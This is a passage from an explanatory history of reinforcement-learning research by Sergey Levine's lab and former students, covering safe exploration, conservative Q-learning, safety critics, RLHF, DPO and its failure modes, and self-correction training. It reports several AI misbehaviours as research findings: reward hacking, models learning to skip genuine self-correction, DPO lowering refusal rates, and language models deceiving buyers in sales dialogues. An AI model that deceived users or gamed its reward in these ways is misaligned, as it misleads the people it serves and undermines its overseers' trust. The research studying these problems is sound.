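Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Another problem is that reversible behavior can still do harm. The cheetah's reset reward depends on its position, its effort and whether it is standing, so a robot that scratched the floor and walked back would count as having left no trace. The method also assumes that the agent can get back from at least one state in which it has done the task perfectly, which rules out tasks that can't be undone, such as frying an egg.

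### Kumar: learning from records

Offline RL avoids dangerous trials, but it tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. The Q-function is fitted only to recorded actions, yet each update uses its estimate for the action the new policy would take next, and that policy favours actions with high estimates.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training. With $y$ as the usual target, conservative Q-learning (CQL) looks for the Q-function that minimises

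$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $D$ is the recorded data, $\mu$ picks the actions that the new policy favours, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of the favoured actions, the second raises the values of recorded ones, and the last keeps the estimates near their targets. If the values are kept in a table instead of a network, one update gives

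$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the recorded actions in that state.

Suppose recorded drivers braked at a junction 90% of the time and accelerated 10% of the time, while the new policy does each half the time. If both targets are 10 and $\alpha$ is 1, the value of accelerating falls to 6 and the value of braking rises to about 10.4. The policy's average value is then about 8.2, which is below 10 even though CQL overestimates the value of braking.

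CQL gives this kind of guarantee. If $\alpha$ is large enough, with high probability the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is no higher than its true value. The estimate for a single action may still be too high. Dropping the term that raises the estimates for recorded actions would give a lower bound for every action, but the estimates would be far lower. Kumar and colleagues compared estimated values with true ones for a simulated one-legged robot. The table shows the estimate minus the true value, so positive numbers are overestimates. BEAR is an earlier method of Kumar's that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

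| Source of the data | CQL | CQL without the raising term | BEAR | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |

The last column suggests a weakness in Leave No Trace, which also relied on the lowest estimate from 20 networks. This worked fairly well when the agent could check the estimates by running new trials. Without new trials, all 20 networks can err in the same direction, and the errors can go uncorrected.

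CQL's policies also performed well, particularly on data from several sources. On a simulated two-legged walker with a mixture of random and expert data, CQL scored 91 and the best of the other methods scored under 3, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. When the data came from a single policy, the gains were usually small. The scores come from D4RL, a benchmark that Justin Fu, Kumar, Levine and others built.

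The word "conservative" can suggest more safety than the method provides. The proof covers tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. Its basic form also assumes that every action appears at least once in each recorded state, so it does not strictly cover the untried actions that caused the problem. The penalty applies only in recorded states, but a policy in use can reach states outside the data.

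More fundamentally, the bound applies only to reward. If the reward doesn't account for pedestrians, a cautious estimate of it provides no information about their safety. The paper proves a "safe policy improvement" result, but "safe" there means that the new policy is unlikely to score much worse than the one that produced the data. If every recorded driver was speeding, a policy that also speeds could meet this standard.

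A cautious agent may underrate unfamiliar actions and so pass over good ones. Kim and Oh (2026) reduce this excess pessimism in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by learning from several recorded steps at a time instead of one. Their method beat single-step methods on D4RL, which again measures how well the policy does its task.

### Safety critics: overestimating danger

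The same penalty can be used to overestimate risk. Homanga Bharadhwaj of the University of Toronto worked on this during a remote visit to Levine's lab, with Kumar and Levine among the co-authors. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a safety critic $Q_C(s,a)$, a network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure. It learns from a signal $c$ that is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. The objective is CQL's with the sign of the penalty reversed:

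$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y_C)^2\big].$$

The target $y_C$ is the usual one with $c$ in place of the reward. Minimising the loss raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy $\pi$ favours. The agent rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a limit.

Suppose a robot can reach for a cup quickly or slowly, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Quick reaches make up 25% of the recorded actions, but the current policy chooses them 65% of the time. If the raw estimate of their risk is 0.06, the penalty adds $0.05\times(0.65/0.25-1)=0.08$. This raises the estimate to 0.14, which exceeds a limit of 0.10.

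Slow reaches, the other action, make up 75% of the data but only 35% of the current policy's choices, so the penalty lowers their estimated risk. If the raw estimate is 0.12, perhaps because the robot tends to spill when it moves slowly, it falls to about 0.09 and the action passes. The policy's average estimated risk has gone up, as intended, but the critic has rejected the safer action and accepted the more dangerous one. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) makes the general objection that the critic is conservative on average but not at every point.

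In practice, the limit is much stricter than 0.10. It is

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V_C),$$

where $\chi$ is the failure rate that the designer will tolerate and $\hat V_C$ is the rate in the previous round of training. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $\chi$ of 0.03, a recent failure rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3%, the limit is negative and no real probability can meet it. The program tries up to 100 candidate actions, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. An agent that has been failing often therefore still acts, on the advice of a critic that may not have learned much yet.

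Bharadhwaj's team tested the method on five simulated tasks:

- A simple point-shaped agent had to reach a goal without dying in traps.
- A car had to do the same.
- A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it.
- The arm had to push a block without letting it leave a marked area.
- A four-legged robot had to walk without falling.

They compared it with ordinary RL, ordinary RL with a penalty of 10 for failing, constrained policy optimization (an established method that limits expected costs), and a version of Leave No Trace's ensemble. In the best case, the new method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and its task rewards were similar or better. Each result comes from only four training runs. Constrained policy optimization and the ensemble eventually got close to zero failures too, but the new method got there much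 sooner.

Some failures remained even when the researchers set the tolerated failure rate to zero, because the agent has to fail a few times before the critic has anything to learn from, and the critic is inaccurate early in training. In the car task, failures fell considerably when the researchers gave the agent 1,000 steps that humans had labeled safe or unsafe before training.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure after each policy update, but the proof requires the critic to overestimate risk by a large enough margin. With the experiments' settings and the paper's worst-case assumption, that margin would have to average more than 28, but the critic's output is capped at 1. The worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't cover the experiments, and the measured failures are better evidence of safety.

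Eysenbach and Chelsea Finn helped develop another safety critic at the same time. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the agent first practices where failure is acceptable, such as in a simulator or on a robot moving slowly. The critic learns which actions lead to failure in that setting, then blocks risky actions while the agent learns a new task. On the new tasks, the agent had substantially fewer accidents and learned faster than with standard RL or earlier safe methods.

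If the critic is trained on data from a reckless early policy, it will rate even a careful step as dangerous, because reckless steps usually followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already blocking risky actions. The practice setting must still be similar enough to the real one. For example, a critic trained only on falls on flat ground may fail to detect the danger of ice.

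Researchers have tried related ideas on physical robots. *Recovery RL* (2020) learns about dangerous areas from recorded data before the task begins, and hands control to a separate recovery policy when a safety violation looks likely. On a robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, its ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next-best method. This is direct evidence of safer learning outside simulation, though only for one task.

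### Gupta: practising without a person in the room

Somebody also has to clear up after a robot's mistakes, and Abhishek Gupta's work with Levine at Berkeley deals with this problem. In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Gupta, Yu and colleagues trained a real four-fingered robot hand, mounted on an arm, to pick up a three-pronged object and turn it in its palm. They split the job into tasks that reset one another. If the hand drops the object, it practises moving it back to the centre of the table, then picking it up and flipping it into the palm, after which it can try turning it again. Each task has its own policy and reward, and the researchers drew up a chart that determines which task comes next.

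The hand practised for about 60 hours without human intervention and learned to turn the object correctly about 70% of the time. In another experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall, succeeding over 60% of the time. People still had to write the rewards beforehand, script the arm's movements for picking objects up and set up a motion-capture system to track the object in the palm.

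These figures measure success, not safety. Leave No Trace tries to prevent failures, whereas Gupta's system uses them as practice. That makes sense only because dropping this object did no harm. A wine glass would have broken on the first drop and ended the experiment. The researchers had also built the hand to survive about 100 hours of rough contact.

Gupta later looked for ways to guide a robot's exploration with very little human attention. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) describes Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), in which people see two situations the robot has reached and pick the one closer to the goal. A network learns from these choices which situations are promising. The robot returns to one of them, explores from there with random actions, and adds the results to its data.

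Reward models for chatbots learn from similar comparisons, but HuGE doesn't train its policy to maximise the learned score. The policy learns from what the robot did. If a sequence of actions ended with the block on the left, it becomes an example of how to move the block to the left. Wrong answers from people therefore slow the search without teaching the robot the wrong goal. This avoids one cause of reward hacking, though only for tasks that consist of reaching a specified goal.

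In a simulated kitchen, 109 people from 13 countries supplied 2,678 comparisons, and the robot learned faster from these than from answers generated by a program. Starting from five demonstrations, a real robot learned to pick up an object and put it somewhere else with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) then removed the need for resets by sending the robot only to situations that its data suggested it could reach.

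Neither system has people judge whether a situation is dangerous. Someone who says one position is closer to the goal may not notice that it is also next to the edge of the table, and the robot starts taking random actions when it gets there.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, published *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, with Levine and Finn among the authors. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robots first learned from offline RL and demonstrations, then practised tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry while people took over to correct them. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Any task the robot didn't complete properly counted as a failure, so a spilled coffee and a broken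 machine would count the same.

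## Former students' work on language models, and what they say about safety

Writing a reward function for a chatbot is harder than writing one for a robot, because no formula describes a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's judgements. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Shane Legg and colleagues introduced its deep-learning form in 2017 for simulated robots and games, and other researchers later applied it to language models. RLHF came from outside Levine's lab, but some of these researchers also worked with Levine or his students. Christiano had worked on adversarial IRL with Finn and Levine in 2016, and Legg and Leike later worked on ReQueST with Reddy.

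Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. The reward model, which learns from people's comparisons, usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the model predicts an even split. If $y_w$ leads by 1, it predicts that people choose $y_w$ 73% of the time. Finally, RL trains the language model, which is the policy $\pi$, to maximise

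$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model from the imitation stage. The expectation after $\beta$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty guards against reward hacking. A reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones people compared, so a policy that strays far from them can produce bad answers that score well.

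### Direct preference optimization

The RL stage takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that skips it. Rafael Rafailov, one of Finn's doctoral students at Stanford, derived the method, and Finn supervised the project with Christopher Manning and Stefano Ermon.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the fact that the best policy for any reward has a closed form:

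$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over every possible answer $y$, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is best because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

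Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy picks the better answer 73% of the time with $\beta=1$, and more than 99.99% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it covers every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big).$$

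The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model. If $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

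Training lowers the average of this loss over all the comparisons. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are 2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. Training has then made the preferred answer about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the other about 0.37 times as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives a predicted preference of $\sigma(0.3)\approx0.57$. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the prediction was 0.5. A prediction of 0.9 would require a gap of about 22.

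Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RL algorithm in RLHF. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which the training data did not include, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did 26% of the time.

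### DPO and inverse RL

The closed form is very similar to the maximum-entropy model behind Finn's and Fu's work, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to $p(\tau)\exp(r(\tau))$. The reference model takes the place of the dynamics, and both formulas contain a sum $Z$ that is too large to compute. Guided cost learning estimated this sum from samples. In DPO it cancels out because people compare two answers to the same prompt, and demonstrations don't provide such comparisons.

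This resemblance doesn't show that DPO grew out of Finn's inverse RL research, and the 2023 paper cites no work on maximum-entropy IRL. It cites four earlier papers for the closed form, including a 2019 paper on weighted regression by Xue Bin Peng, Kumar, Grace Zhang and Levine. According to its list of contributions, Archit Sharma started the team's discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. The paper also uses Levine's 2018 tutorial to analyse why the RL stage is unstable.

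A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, again including Finn, wrote in *From r to Q* (2024) that their work builds on maximum-entropy RL and inverse RL. They credited the closed form to Ziebart's 2008 paper and Levine's tutorial. DPO's debt to Levine and Kumar is therefore documented from the start, but the explicit link to inverse RL came later.

The 2024 paper also treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action, and shows that DPO then recovers a reward only up to shaping. In Fu's work, shaping could cause bad behaviour when the dynamics changed. When a model writes text, the dynamics never change, because each new token is added to the end. The ambiguity could matter more for a model that uses software tools or talks with people, because their responses can change.

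Eric Mitchell, a DPO co-author whose advisers were Finn and Manning, gave a guest lecture on RLHF in Levine's CS 285 in November 2023. The lecture probably covered both the standard method and DPO, since Mitchell explained both in an MIT talk with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members*, Mitchell went on to OpenAI, Sharma to Google DeepMind and Rafailov to Thinking Machines.

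### Where DPO goes wrong

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the example above, log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss as 2 and −1, even though the preferred answer would have become less likely. The probability it loses has to go to other answers, which may be worse.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed that this happens even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose sharply. They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

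This happens because the model represents the two answers in similar ways, so making one less likely also makes the other less likely. Razin and colleagues devised a score for this similarity and removed the most similar pairs from the training data, which prevented the fall in refusals. Removing these pairs worked better than the common remedy of also training the model to imitate the preferred answers. DPO can therefore still be useful for safety training, but developers have to check the data for such pairs.

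*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the true reward even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Ordinary RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised it. The failure arises when the language model can't represent the ideal policy, because DPO's result then depends on how often people compared each pair of responses.

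*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points to the reference model as a cause of this problem. Suppose the reference model assigns the worse answer 148 times the probability of the better one, a log-ratio of 5. Reducing the log-ratio by 3, as in the example above, satisfies DPO's test of improvement over the reference model, but the trained model still assigns the worse answer about 7 times the probability of the better one. Training can also stall at this point because the updates get weaker. RLHF can have the same problem if its penalty for diverging from the reference model is too high.

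DPO was still an established method in 2025, when *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* described it as simpler and more stable than RLHF. But attention had moved to RL on tasks where a program can check the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of RL as central to reasoning models from 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models can learn from correct answers or passed software tests, without people's preferences. DPO remains relevant for tasks where nobody can write a program to check the answer.

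### Kumar: rewarding good reasoning

Aviral Kumar, now at Carnegie Mellon, has worked on this newer kind of training. At Google DeepMind, his team tried to teach models to correct their own mistakes. Before this training, the model solved 52.6% of mathematics problems on its first attempt, but its score fell to 41.4% after it was told to look for errors.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding correct answers did not teach a model to correct its own mistakes. The model learned to give its best answer at the first attempt and then change little or nothing. The reward was accurate, but the model could earn it this way as well as through the self-correction the researchers wanted.

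Their method, SCoRe, starts by training the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. The original model's second attempts scored about 11 percentage points lower than its first, and after training they scored about 4 points higher, a change of 15.6 points.

Mathematical proofs are harder to reward, because a program can't check an argument in ordinary prose the way it can check a final number. In *QED-Nano* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues, including Kumar, trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write proofs for olympiad problems. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs, some of them wrong, written by a much larger model, and then trained it with RL on problems from a set of about 5,000.

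Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with up to 7 points for intermediate steps and deductions for particular mistakes. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, used these schemes to mark the proofs, and the marks served as the reward. The program sampled 16 attempts per problem and made the better ones more likely. In a further round of RL, the model learned to work in stages, continuing each time from a summary of its progress.

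QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a test of olympiad proofs, and 57% when it could write many proofs, combine them and choose the best. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that the higher score used about 22 times as many tokens.

The marking scheme tracks the intended goal better than a check of the final answer does, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. But one language model still assigns the reward, using instructions from another, and it may give high marks to a wrong proof. Qu and colleagues also trained without the KL penalty that keeps an RLHF policy near its reference model. Scores on separate tests rose along with the training reward, which is evidence that the model was learning more than how to get high marks.

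### Gupta and Jaques: when people disagree

Standard RLHF assumes that everyone shares one reward function. If half the users want detailed answers and half want short ones, the reward model learns to score both equally. If one group is larger, the model may learn only that group's preferences.

Abhishek Gupta and Natasha Jaques, who both work at the University of Washington, jointly led a project on this problem. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, gave the reward model another input, $z$, which represents what is distinctive about a user. One network reads a few of the user's past comparisons and estimates $z$. The reward model then predicts new choices with

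$$p(A\succ B\mid z)=\sigma\big(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\big).$$

Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises estimates of $z$ that are far from a standard distribution. The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2 correctly predicted a user's choice.

| Test | Standard reward model | With $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two users who disagree about pets | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two users, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
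| Four users, each with a different priority | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The users were artificial. In the helpfulness and honesty test, one always chose the answer with the higher helpfulness score, and the other always chose the more honest answer. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two agreed, so a model with a single reward could hardly do better than chance. Real people are less consistent and agree more often. The language experiments only predicted users' choices, although the team also trained policies that adapted to each user in simulated robot tasks.

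A chatbot that followed the first of those two users' preferences exactly would give a less honest answer whenever it seemed more helpful. Developers who personalise chatbots therefore still have to decide which preferences a system should refuse to serve.

### Abdulhai and Levine: deception in conversation

Marwa Abdulhai, a Berkeley researcher, studied honesty directly with Levine, Jaques and Yarin Gal. A statement can be true and still mislead, so Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured what the listener ends up believing. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

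$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and $n$ is the number of things the speaker said.

Suppose a house has no garage, but two remarks by the seller raise a buyer's belief that it has one from 50% to 90%. If no other belief changes, the score is $(0.9-0.5)/2=0.2$. A seller who never mentions the garage may leave the belief at 50% and score zero, so the measure can miss deception by silence.

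The researchers had language models play both speaker and listener in four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over objects. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.74 for the best of the four other measures.

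The models deceived in about 26% of their turns without being told to, as judged by a language model. RLHF and similar training had mixed effects. After such training, Llama-3.1-8B's belief misalignment, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task, where misleading the buyer helps close the deal.

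Abdulhai and colleagues then used PPO to train the 8-billion-parameter model on whole conversations in the house task, with a penalty for belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-trained version's 0.49. The paper reports no significant sacrifice in task performance, but the task reward was 0.40 instead of 0.53, about a quarter lower. Training the model only to imitate a filtered set of conversations reduced the misalignment score to 0.25 and kept the task reward at 0.52.

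Of the language model papers discussed here that Levine co-authored, this one addresses AI alignment most directly. It shows that RL can reduce deception as well as encourage it. But the researchers trained and tested the model with the same measure, so it may have learned partly to satisfy the program that estimates beliefs. Also, none of the listeners were real buyers.

### What the former students say about safety

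Finn's slides for the last lecture of Stanford's CS 224R, *Frontiers & Open Problems in Deep RL*, apparently date from spring 2025 and list safety among the open problems. The examples are medicine, self-driving cars, mental health counselling, and legal and political discourse. Finn argues that formal guarantees usually rest on assumptions that fail in the real world, and that large-scale machine learning is arguably the best way to handle unexpected situations. But such learning needs data, and Finn notes that collecting large amounts of data on unsafe situations "has had horrific ramifications".

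Finn therefore asks whether systems can learn what is unsafe without many examples of accidents, perhaps by using synthetic data or prior knowledge, and whether they can try new behaviour gradually while staying safe. Eysenbach's and Bharadhwaj's work on safe exploration addressed the same questions in simulated robots.

The slides also cover problems with learning from preferences, the basis of DPO. "People don't actually give good preferences!" according to one slide, because they favour answers that agree with them or sound confident. Another has a warning that RLHF makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. The slides treat safety as a matter of accidents, bad advice and unreliable systems, and don't discuss AI escaping human control.

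Gupta's paper with Jaques objects that a small group of AI researchers chooses the values that RLHF teaches, and argues that safe models need to account for differences between people. Because the paper is joint work about one method, it isn't a statement of Gupta's overall view of AI risk.

It is unclear what Kumar, Eysenbach, Fu and Reddy think about the risks of advanced AI. Their research doesn't settle the question, since someone might study reward learning or safe exploration simply to make a robot work.
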